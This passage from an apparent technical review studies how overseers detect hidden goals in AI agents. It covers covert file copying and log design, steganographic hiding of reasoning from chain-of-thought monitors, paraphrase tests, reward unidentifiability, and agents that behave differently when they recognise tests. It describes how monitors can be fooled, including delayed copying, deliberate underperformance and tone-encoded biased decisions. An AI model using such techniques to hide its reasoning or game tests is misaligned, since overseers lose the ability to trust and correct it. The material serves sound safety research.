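Each redesign also burdens honest work. A permission layer slows every agent with a legitimate reason to copy files, and a detailed log takes storage and someone's time. The benchmark results suggest that these burdens are often unavoidable, because in many problems no restriction reduced the WCD without making at least one goal harder to reach.

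### Hiding the user's business from outsiders

An agent mostly does what its user asks, so a log that reveals the agent's goal usually reveals the user's goal too. In *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas consider WCD from the point of view of the person being observed, who benefits when it is high. Mobile phone masts can still locate someone who turns off their phone's GPS, but less precisely, so an observer takes longer to work out where they are going.

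Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, modify the airport grid in one case to reveal a passenger's gate early and in another to keep it private. Removing one move makes the gate obvious from the first step, while removing four moves forces everyone on a shortest path to take four steps before their gate shows. The worst-case distinctiveness (WCD), the maximum number of steps a passenger on a shortest path can take before the gate shows, is also 4 in the original grid, but there a passenger can reveal the gate earlier by turning at once. To guarantee privacy, the designer has to raise the minimum number of steps before a goal shows, not only the maximum.

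Oversight and privacy can both be satisfied if they concern different facts. Suppose some folders contain health records, and the agent opens them (*h*) before moving the files. The user wants nobody outside to learn of *h*, and the overseer wants to learn of any copy *c*. In the logic of knowledge used by Bollig, where *o* is the overseer and *a* the outsider, the joint requirement is

G(*c* → Xⁿ K*ₒ* P *c*) ∧ G ¬K*ₐ* P *h*

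The first half is diagnosability with a deadline of *n* steps, and the second is opacity. Log C satisfies both with *n* = 2, even if the outsider reads the whole log, because the alert depends on the act of copying and not on the files' contents. A log of every file the agent opens would not reveal copying any sooner, and it would expose the health records.

If the overseer must be able to detect the same fact that has to stay hidden from an outsider, the overseer must see something the outsider doesn't. For example, a company might want to know when an agent copies its files but keep competitors from finding out. If an outsider can reconstruct the overseer's log, the outsider knows everything the overseer knows, and no design can meet both requirements. The company could let outsiders see only Log A and send the alert *q* over a private channel. Extra sensors can undermine such a design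 because, as Yin points out, an intruder may overhear what they transmit. Some researchers therefore look for the way of using sensors that gives the overseer the most information without revealing the secret.

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) applies a version of the joint requirement to a single plan. It searches for a plan that leaves at least *k* goals possible from an adversary's view and at most *j* from a friendly observer's, tracking what each observer would believe after every step. But the agent itself chooses the plan, so the method gives an overseer no assurance about an agent that tries to hide its goal.

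### Agents that know about the design

Keren and colleagues divide goal recognition into three settings: the agent ignores the observer, tries to help, or tries to hide its goal. Their designs are for agents that ignore the observer, though they allow for agents that waste steps on purpose, up to a known limit.

A strategic agent can use the designer's own tools to hide its goal. The program that computes the WCD also finds a path that keeps the goal hidden for that long, and the privacy paper recommends such paths to people who want to hide their goals. An agent that acts optimally can follow one without taking a longer route, and the WCD already accounts for this. The guarantee weakens when the agent is willing to take a longer route than the designer expected. With the airport barrier, the WCD is 0 for passengers who take the shortest route and 6 for those willing to take two extra steps.

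The limits for Logs B, C and D also hold only if the agent copies the files on its first job. If a covert agent can delay the copying, the part of the log that fits both goals can grow without limit in all three.

Detecting the copy itself avoids this weakness, because diagnosability also covers wasteful and patient agents. Keren and colleagues also mention a 2017 game-theoretic version of goal recognition design, in which a defender changes the environment to expose attackers who disguise their targets.

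These guarantees apply only to the ways of copying that the model includes. An agent that knows that the log records *c* could avoid the copying tool and put the files' contents in its final report, which the log shows only as *d*.

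## Steganography as a hidden channel

In every log so far, *d* has meant only that the tidying agent reported it was done. But an agent that writes its report in ordinary language can phrase it in many ways, and its choice of phrasing can carry a message to a reader who knows the code. This is steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Unlike encryption, which hides what a message means, steganography hides the fact that there is a message.

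### The prisoners and the warden

The standard version of the problem comes from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they exchange. If he finds anything that looks like a code, he will put them both in solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary.

Cachin later gave a statistical criterion for whether such a scheme is secure. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, state it using two distributions, P₀ for innocent messages and P₁ for messages with hidden content. The scheme is ε-secure if

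D(P₁ ‖ P₀) ≤ ε

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If ε is 0, the two distributions are identical and no statistical test can tell the messages apart.

A small ε makes hidden content hard to detect in a single letter. Suppose half of all letters have hidden content and ε is 0.0021, the divergence in the file-opening example. By Pinsker's inequality, a warden who judges one letter will be right at most 51.6% of the time. But the evidence adds up over independent letters, as it did over the agent's steps. Prisoners who write one letter a day would take six years to produce the 2,200 letters needed for a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

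### An innocent message as the cover

Steganography fits the definition of opacity if we treat the text of a message as the log and whether it has hidden content as the secret. The harmless run is then an innocent message with the same text. The scheme is opaque if an innocent sender could have written each text that the prisoners use. When the number of possible texts is finite, this condition is equivalent to the divergence being finite.

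Cachin's criterion is stricter than opacity because it also requires that an innocent sender write those texts about as often. Suppose the prisoners' code produces a strange letter about the weather that an innocent prisoner would write once in a million letters. The scheme can still be opaque, but a warden who sees such a letter every week will become suspicious. Under perfect security, the two distributions are identical, so no letter can prove that it contains a hidden message or that it doesn't.

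The recipient reads the same text as the warden but learns more from it. In a discrete-event model, two observers with the same model and observations always know the same things. To represent the prisoners, the modeller must therefore treat the key as something the recipient observed earlier and the warden did not.

Opacity assumes an overseer with unlimited computing power, so the correspondence does not hold for readers with limited computing power. A steganographic scheme that is not opaque can still be safe in practice, because no real warden could work out the secret in time. Hopper and colleagues covered this case in 2002 with a definition that only requires hidden messages to look innocent to a reader with limited computing power.

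Processing a message can also help a limited reader learn more from it, whereas an ideal overseer could already extract the same information from the original. For example, a monitor that reads only English may learn a great deal from a translation.

### No trusted sample of innocent reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often have another model read this text for signs of harmful plans. A model that could hide its real reasoning in a trace about something else would defeat this monitoring.

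Cachin's criterion is hard to apply to reasoning traces because nobody knows P₀, the distribution of innocent traces. A prison warden could collect letters from prisoners who have nothing to plan, but a developer would first have to know which traces are innocent, which is what the test is meant to determine. Anwar and colleagues point out that traces from another model are a poor substitute because normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods.

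Researchers have instead asked a second model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible. That model can miss hidden content that looks completely normal, or flag strange text that is a harmless by-product of training. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, has produced traces with very odd word choices, and it is unclear whether they meant anything. Even a perfect sample of innocent text would not help detect a perfectly secure scheme, and Anwar and colleagues note that modern language models make such schemes increasingly practical.

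### Usable information and the steganographic gap

The prisoners hide messages because they want to escape, so a warden could also watch what they do after reading each other's letters. Anwar and colleagues build their measure on this idea. An auditor picks a question with a known answer and checks how much a message helps different readers answer it.

Let Y be the correct answer, X the background that every reader sees, and Z the message. A family V contains all the ways in which one kind of reader can turn what it sees into an answer, and a utility function *u* scores the answers. The best average score that such a reader can achieve without the message is

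U_V(Y | X) = sup over *d* in V of E[*u*(Y, *d*(X))]

and U_V(Y | X, Z) is the best average score with it. The usable information in the message is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

A message in French may contain a lot of information in the ordinary sense, but none of it is usable by readers who know only English. If V includes every possible reader and *u* is a logarithmic score, the formula gives mutual information, the usual measure of shared information.

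The auditor then compares two readers. The Receiver knows the code. The Sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who does not. The steganographic gap is how much more the message helps the Receiver, and the normalised gap expresses this as a share of the Receiver's benefit:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Δ̃ = Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose the tidying agent copies the files on half of its jobs and includes a hidden signal in each report to indicate whether it did. Without the report, the Receiver and the Sentinel can only guess, and each is right 50% of the time. With it, the Receiver is right 90% of the time and the Sentinel 60%. The report raises the Receiver's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing that by the Receiver's 40-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, the fraction of the Receiver's gain that the Sentinel does not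 get.

Cachin's criterion is a special case in which the auditor asks whether a message has hidden content, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the Sentinel has unlimited computing power. If the Receiver always knows the answer, the normalised gap is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap, so a perfectly secure scheme has a normalised gap of 1.

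For other questions, the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, not how much of it there is. One hidden bit that settles a decision can produce a large gap, while a long hidden message irrelevant to the auditor's question produces none. Some AI companies may put invisible watermarks in their models' text to show where it came from, but these don't affect the gap unless the auditor asks about the text's origin.

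### What the experiments measured

When a model encodes its reasoning, it is both the sender and the Receiver. The auditor gives the trace back to the model and separately to a Sentinel, and makes both answer without further reasoning. Anwar and colleagues considered current models' steganographic abilities too weak to study directly, so they created the hidden reasoning themselves. Their experiments test whether the measure works, but provide little evidence about what models do unprompted.

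The simplest experiment used school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and a coin-flip puzzle. The Receiver, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, read its own traces in plain text. The Sentinel read copies with some share of the words scrambled by a simple cipher. When the Sentinel was the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no scrambling to 1 with every word scrambled. A smaller Sentinel had negative gaps at low levels of scrambling because, without the traces, it did worse than the Receiver and so gained more from reading them.

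In the coin-flip puzzle, a model must track which side of a coin is up. The researchers trained one model to reason about it with two codewords, another with four (including the same two), and a third with none. They then tested the models on each other's traces.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| four codewords | no codewords | 0.92 |
| two codewords | no codewords | 0.70 |
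| four codewords | two codewords | 0.29 |

When the Receiver and the Sentinel were the same model, the gap was about zero. The Sentinel is missing two codewords in both of the last two rows, but the gaps are very different. A Sentinel with half of a code can probably infer some of the rest from context. Counting unfamiliar words therefore would not predict what the Sentinel gets from a trace, so an auditor has to measure it.

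A more realistic experiment trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it wrote programs with a secret backdoor. The auditor had to work out which input would open the backdoor. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5, so the most capable Sentinel may not be the best one. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them read each other's codes, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards interfered.

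The result also depends on what the auditor asks. In another test, a cipher scrambled the words of each trace but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the auditor asked for the answer to the problem, because the numbers were enough to work it out. It rose sharply when the auditor asked whether the trace mentioned that the model was being evaluated, because that information was only in the words.

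When the researchers forced Sentinels to reason for longer about the coin-flip traces with two codewords, the Sentinels worked out the code more often and the gap shrank. The researchers also trained a paraphraser to rewrite traces to reduce the gap without changing the Receiver's answers. It removed almost all of the gap by making the traces easier for the Sentinel to read.

In the last experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided each case from its own summary. The training data favoured applicants of one nationality, but the model was penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to signal the decision through the tone of the summary. The untrained version of the model could also read this signal. Both versions predicted the decision correctly about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap.

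This is the right result for a measure of hidden information, but it would not reassure someone checking for discrimination, because the model was still deciding by nationality. Neither reader could recover an applicant's nationality from the summary. A gap of zero shows that the Sentinel can get as much from the text as the Receiver can, but the text still may not give the real reason for a decision.

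### When the gap can be measured

Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the method:

- The auditor can intercept the message and replay it to different readers.
- The auditor can test the readers' decisions safely, without real and irreversible effects.
- The hidden content affects those decisions soon enough for the test to pick it up.

Reasoning traces usually meet all three, since an auditor can copy the text and run the model in a sandbox. A report from the tidying agent might not, because it could hide a password that another agent won't use until next month, and that agent may do nothing unusual during the test.

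Even when the conditions hold, the method can miss hidden messages in ways that better measurement would not fix. Anwar and colleagues prove that a message that is useful in practice can appear useless in the test if its meaning depends on a fact the auditor left out, such as whether the model is being evaluated. They also prove that for any finite list of audit questions, some hidden message produces no gap on those questions but does produce one on another question. Such a message has to be irrelevant to every question on the list, so a list that covers the harms an auditor cares about will miss fewer dangerous messages.

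The auditor also has to know how well each reader can do at its best. The gap will be too large if the Sentinel underperforms, which may make an honest model look deceptive, and too small if the Receiver does. A deceptive model therefore has a reason to underperform on purpose, but it would have to match the Sentinel's level to close the gap without looking suspiciously bad. Anwar and colleagues suggest making this harder by keeping the Sentinel's identity secret or using several Sentinels.

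A positive gap may only mean that the Sentinel is less capable than the Receiver, so using several Sentinels also helps with interpreting it. A gap that persists with very capable Sentinels is better evidence of a code, but it is not evidence of intent, because a model can develop a private shorthand without trying to hide anything.

### The paraphrase test

According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading AI company that had publicly reported testing its models for encoded reasoning as of April 2026. Its test works as follows:

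1. Collect reasoning traces that led to correct answers, and have another model paraphrase them.
2. Take two copies of the model as it was before its reinforcement learning. Train one on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases.
3. Compare how well the two copies solve new problems.

One test for steganography trains one copy of a model on the original reasoning traces and another on paraphrases of them. If the original wording carried hidden reasoning that the model needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse. In 2025, Anthropic ran this test with 10,000 mathematics traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two copies were almost equally accurate. Anthropic used the test again for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

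Equal performance can mean that there was no code, that the code survived the paraphrasing, or that neither copy learned to use it. Worse performance can mean that the paraphraser removed a code or damaged the ordinary reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues taught a model six codes for hiding an applicant's nationality in a loan summary. They then tested whether a model that knew each code could still read it after light or heavy paraphrasing. The light paraphraser used instructions adapted from Anthropic's, and the heavy one was told to disrupt any hidden channel it could.

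| Where the code was | Accuracy on original summaries | After light paraphrasing | After heavy paraphrasing | Gap on original summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting (2 codes) | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% | 34–52 points |
| Wording (2 codes) | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% | 27–28 points |
| Meaning (2 codes) | 100% | 100% | 95–100% | 28–48 points |

A reader who knows nothing about the code is right about 70% of the time on an ordinary summary, so one would expect a gap of around 30 points. Light paraphrasing fully removed only one of the six codes. Heavy paraphrasing did more, but it also distorted 16% of the summaries, in one case changing "annual expenses" of $18,742 to monthly ones. Neither had much effect on the codes based on meaning, and a better paraphraser would not solve this, since paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning.

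The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, but the test somewhat favored the measure. The auditor asked about the loan decision, which was exactly what the codes revealed, and the researchers had trained the Receiver to read them. An auditor with a real model would have neither advantage. One of the larger gaps was also partly due to the unfamiliar style of the summaries, which lowered the Sentinel's accuracy. It was right only 48% of the time, but this rose to 65% when it first rewrote each summary in its own style.

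The codes were also artificial, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge. A code that a model picked up by accident in training might be messier and easier to remove. Their results show that the paraphrase test can miss a code, but they don't show that it missed one in Claude.

### Whether deployed models encode their reasoning

Different researchers use "encoded reasoning" for different things. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, separate three abilities:

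- steganographic messaging, where a model hides information it already has inside innocent text
- encoded reasoning, where it reasons in a form that others cannot read but that does not look innocent
- steganographic reasoning, where it works through a problem inside text that seems to be about something else

The last would be the most serious for monitoring, and Schulz and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed it in a production model. Because many people read these traces, the lack of observed cases is fairly good evidence against clumsy codes, but it is weaker evidence against good ones, which would look like ordinary reasoning.

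They offer three possible explanations for why nobody has seen it. Training may put little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models may lack the necessary control over their traces, or the skill may be hard to learn. They test the last explanation by trying to teach models the skill.

On most tasks, models learned steganographic reasoning only when the researchers trained them directly on worked examples, and some never learned it. Those that did needed between 2.4 and 20 times as many training steps as for messaging. With reinforcement learning, one model was almost perfect at messaging after about 100 steps, but after 760 steps of training on steganographic reasoning it got only 69% of the hidden values right. It usually got the first hidden value right and was near chance from the third on. It was probably working out the first steps internally and then encoding the results,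 which counts as messaging rather than steganographic reasoning.

The results were different on one cover task that made hiding information especially easy. GPT-5.5 managed steganographic reasoning on it from instructions and examples alone, though eight other models did not. It solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any written working. So the skill is hard to learn in general but already possible in favourable conditions. The models did this reasoning in their answers, with their reasoning traces switched off, so the experiments show what models can learn rather than what they tend to do.

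Training pressure is a less comforting explanation, because a developer who penalises suspicious reasoning could create it by accident. Schulz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained against a monitor learned both messaging and encoded reasoning without being taught either. But their own results suggest that a model could learn both and still be unable to reason steganographically.

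Models' lack of control over their chains of thought is becoming a weaker safeguard. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little such control. By November, another OpenAI paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it.

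The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar trend in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). They still struggle to keep this up in traces tens of thousands of words long. AISI explicitly told the models to leave the content out, and it gave no figures for how often models do so in ordinary use.

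## Why the same behaviour can fit different goals

In the earlier sections, the overseer had a correct model of the agent and usually a list of goals that included the true one. With a new AI agent, the overseer has neither. Without a list, the overseer has to infer the goal from the agent's actions, and more than one goal would nearly always explain them.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, given a reward function that assigns a number to each step. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. Economists have a closely related method for inferring preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a basic problem that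 the two fields share.

Two states are enough to show that the same behaviour can fit different goals. A folder is either untidy (U) or tidy (T), and at each step the agent leaves it alone or changes it. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ = 0.9 per step, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later. The overseer sees every action. The agent always tidies an untidy folder and leaves a tidy one alone.

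The obvious explanation is a reward R of 1 for every step that ends with a tidy folder. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every policy is then equally good, including this one. So does any rescaled version αR + c with α > 0, since neither the units nor a fixed bonus affects which policy is best. Potential-based shaping produces a less obvious family of rewards. Take any function Φ of the state and set

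R′(*s*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where *s* is the state before the step and *s′* the state after it. In the discounted total for a whole run, all the Φ terms cancel except −Φ(*s*₀), which belongs to the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so the ranking of its policies stays the same.

With Φ(U) = 0, two choices of Φ(T) give these rewards:

| Step | R | R′ with Φ(T) = 10 | R′ with Φ(T) = −10 |
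|---|---|---|---|
| untidy, stays untidy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| untidy, becomes tidy | 1 | 10 | −8 |
| tidy, stays tidy | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| tidy, becomes untidy | 0 | −10 | 10 |

The last reward gives the agent −8 for tidying the folder and +10 for making a mess. An agent that maximises this reward still tidies up, because leaving the folder tidy then earns 2 per step for ever, which is worth 20. Messing up a tidy folder and then tidying it again would be worth only 19. Under all three rewards, the observed action is worth exactly 1 more than the alternative in both states.

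### Noise helps, and new conditions hurt

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than a perfect agent does. In Boltzmann rationality, a common model of noisy behaviour, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward from taking that action and then acting optimally. With β = 1, the agent makes the better move 73% of the time under each reward in the table. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88%. An overseer who knows β can therefore detect rescaling but not shaping.

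Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, the same behaviour can fit different rewards. The rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour differ only by potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average. These rewards all rank policies in the same order, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Perfectly optimal behaviour shows which policies are best but, except in special cases, not how the others rank.

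The ambiguity can matter a great deal in a new environment. Suppose the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.7. An agent with reward R still tidies. The last reward in the table is now equivalent to losing 1 for every step that ends with a tidy folder, so an agent with that reward makes a mess and leaves it, even though the two agents behaved identically before the change.

Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor, however small, can cause such a reversal, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next. The same is true of any change in how the environment responds to actions. Smaller changes require more extreme rewards, though. In the folder example, a discount factor of 0.89 reverses the agent's behaviour only if Φ(T) is below −100. The theorem therefore shows that inferred rewards can't be guaranteed to work in slightly different conditions, but not that they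 usually fail there.

If the overseer wrongly assumes that the agent is Boltzmann rational, the inferred reward will still identify the best policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. An overseer who wrongly assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal has no such guarantee.

### Separating what an agent wants from how well it plans

So far the overseer has known, at least roughly, how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a pair (*p*, R), where R is the reward and the planner *p* turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills and biases. The overseer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(R), and has to infer both *p* and R from it.

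For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Even complete knowledge of the policy therefore rules out no reward at all. The agent that tidies the folder could be:

- a competent agent that wants a tidy folder
- an agent that wants an untidy folder and always chooses the worst action for getting one
- an agent that wants nothing and follows a script.

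Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't justify rejecting the last two explanations, though most people would find them far-fetched. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds very little to the program, so the explanation in which the agent gets everything wrong is about as simple as the one in which it is competent. The script is close to the simplest explanation possible, because any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy.

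They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the script, because it has to describe human biases in detail. They don't prove this claim, and it applies less clearly to an AI agent, whose biases may be simpler, whereas the sign reversal applies to any agent.

The pairs (*p*, R) and (−*p*, −R) produce the same actions, so an overseer who only wants to predict this agent can use either. The choice matters when someone combines the inferred reward with a different planner, for example to predict how a more capable successor with the same goal would behave. Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with AI systems that learn what people want by watching them and then pursue it.

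People nevertheless often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from observation alone. The usual assumption about AI agents is that they are reasonably good at getting what they want. Cost-based goal recognition relies on this assumption, and so does anyone who reads *r c m d* and concludes that the agent wanted a copy.

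### Testing the agent in chosen environments

An overseer who assumes that the agent acts optimally can learn much more by changing the environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square *x* in a maze. The agent may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square *y* on the way. If the overseer moves the walls so that *x* is 11 steps away and *y* only 4, an agent that values *y* enough will go to *y* instead.

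They leave aside the zero reward and rescaling, because no experiment could settle either, and show how to remove the remaining ambiguity when the overseer can design any environment. The method has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. One environment can test many pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates.
2. For every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is almost indifferent. Those odds give the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

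The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, it takes about 27: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

A real overseer usually has less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated a 10-by-10 maze in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5. After 25 mazes, chosen one at a time to rule out as many rewards as possible, the largest error was about 0.27. With randomly chosen mazes it was 0.97 at best.

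These results require the reward to depend only on the state where the agent arrives. They don't cover the shaped rewards in the folder example, which also depend on the previous state. Changing the environment never distinguishes those rewards, because the Φ terms cancel however the environment responds, but changing the discount factor can. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for agents with a certain kind of noisy behaviour, two different discount factors or sufficiently different environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant. In the folder example, Boltzmann-rational agents with the three rewards all choose the tidy option 73% of the time at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.7 they choose it 73%, 95% and 27% of the time, so the overseer can tell them apart.

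The assumption of optimal behaviour is a bigger problem for language-model agents. Arghal, Chen and colleagues consider Amin and Singh's assumptions unlikely to hold for such agents (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). In one of their tests, an agent had to reach a goal square on a grid that also contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 17% of runs. An overseer who assumed optimal behaviour would have to conclude that the agent valued the key, although it may simply have been distracted.

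### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour, because its actions also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on how well an overseer can predict an agent's choices in conditions it has not yet faced. They assume the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chooses the action that is best according to that model. The overseer knows the agent's utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and the outcomes of every available action in the training environment. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its model predicts those outcomes correctly.

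The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 helps all of these patients, and treatment 0 helps half of them. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients taking a second drug, which gives all of them this blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

For the 40% who would have had this blood pressure anyway, treatment 1 is ahead by 0.2 (0.4 − 0.2). But the training data doesn't show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure changed, so the AI could believe anything about them. At one extreme, it believes that treatment 1 would help them all and treatment 0 would help none, and at the other it believes the reverse. Its overall preference for treatment 1 could be anywhere from −0.4 (0.2 − 0.6) to 0.8 (0.2 + 0.6), so the overseer can't rule out either choice.

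Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the general condition. If the outcome is simply success or failure and the agent receives no other information, the overseer can rule out an action *d\** in the new condition *z* exactly when there is another action *d* with

Pr(*z* and success | *d*) + Pr(*z* and failure | *d\**) > 1

If the agent's actions don't affect whether *z* occurs, neither term can be larger than the probability of *z*. Even in the most favourable case, *z* must therefore have occurred in more than half of the training data. By this test, if the storage monitor was on for most of training, an overseer can't rule out anything the agent might do when it is off.

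The table gives lower bounds on how strongly the AI prefers each treatment. A positive number in either column would let the overseer rule out the other treatment. The bounds widen as the assumptions become more realistic.

| What the overseer can assume | Preference for treatment 1 over 0 | Preference for treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and the new drug fixes blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |
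| As above, but the AI's model may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy, which is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the treatment succeeds | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of new patients have this blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The proxy case most closely resembles a hidden goal. The bounds are still somewhat informative because the overseer knows how closely the proxy followed success in training. If nothing connects the agent's real goal with the utility the overseer measures, both bounds fall to −1, and training behaviour gives no information about new conditions.

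Observing the agent in several environments, or knowing something about the causes at work, can narrow the bounds. But some questions stay open however much behaviour we observe. Bellot and colleagues say that an AI intends to be fair if, in its own model, changing a person's group would not change the expected outcome. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with this intention and also with a large departure from it, so behaviour alone can't show that an AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

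### Agents that can recognise a test

Overseers often test an agent before letting it do real work. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies agents that can react to signs of being tested. The agent's policy, π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*), is the probability that it takes action *a* after history *h* when it sees the sign *z*. The sign can be anything correlated with testing, such as a standard phrase at the start of the prompt. θ is a hypothesis about what the agent is really like.

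The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tests cover only a finite set of histories.
2. Policies can depend on *z*.
3. There are two hypotheses, θ and θ′, whose policies agree on every history the tests cover and differ on others.

It concludes that no test of this kind can distinguish θ from θ′. Passing the tests shows only that the agent's policy is one of those that comply when tested.

The theorem follows almost entirely from the third assumption. If two policies behave identically throughout the tests, they must produce the same results, and the proof confirms this by writing out the probabilities. The proof doesn't require the policies to depend on *z*. The theorem would also hold for an agent that can't recognise tests but copies files only from folders with more than 10,000 files, if every test folder is smaller. It doesn't show that a particular real agent has a counterpart that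 behaves the same way in the tests but differently elsewhere.

Test awareness matters for a reason the theorem doesn't capture. If an agent can't recognise tests, the overseer can keep adding test cases until they cover the jobs that matter. But an agent that recognises tests may behave differently in a test than in a real job, even when the folder and instructions are exactly the same. Running more tests of the same recognisable kind won't help, even infinitely many.

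In a simulation, Santos-Grueiro compared two policies for crossing a grid with lava on it. The cautious policy always avoided the lava, while the risky one took dangerous shortcuts unless it saw plenty of guardrails. Guardrails were always present in tests but only half the time afterwards. Over 100,000 test runs, the cautious policy failed 0.009% of the time and the risky one 0.008%. After testing, the cautious policy failed 0.024% of the time and the risky one 48%. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to follow one rule when its instructions announced a test and another when they didn't. This shows that such policies are possible, but not that models develop them unprompted.

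This class of policies extends observation equivalence from single runs to whole policies, with the testing procedure as the observation map. Suppose the overseer has Log B, which records every copy, but reads it only for test jobs. An agent that copies files only on real jobs will leave the same *r m d d …* as an honest agent in every log the overseer reads, so Log B is no better than Log A for this overseer.

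### What behaviour can still establish

Behavioural evidence still has some value despite these results, because it can refute a hypothesis even when it can't confirm one. A single *c* in Log B rules out an agent that never copies files, and if the agent made the copy during a test, it also rules out one that always behaves well when tested. Santos-Grueiro also says that passing a test doesn't imply deception.

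Tests also narrow the possibilities, up to a limit. Suppose the overseer initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent is honest, a 9% chance that it copies files whether or not it is being tested, and a 1% chance that it copies them only outside tests. If the agent copies no files in enough tests, the overseer can practically rule out the second possibility, which raises the chance that the agent is honest to 90/91, or about 98.9%. More tests of the same kind can't raise it further, because both an honest agent and one that copies files only outside tests would pass them. Further confidence has to come from other sources, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the agent or evidence from inside the model.

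Tests can also limit how badly an agent behaves on real jobs if it has trouble telling tests from real jobs. Santos-Grueiro proves that the agent's behaviour differs little between the two when its observations carry little information about whether it is being tested. Similar reasoning gives a simpler bound. Suppose tests and real jobs are equally likely, and the agent can guess which one it faces correctly at most 55% of the time. Then no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely on real jobs than in tests. The agent could reach this limit by copying files only when it saw a sign that appeared on 10% of real jobs and never in tests.

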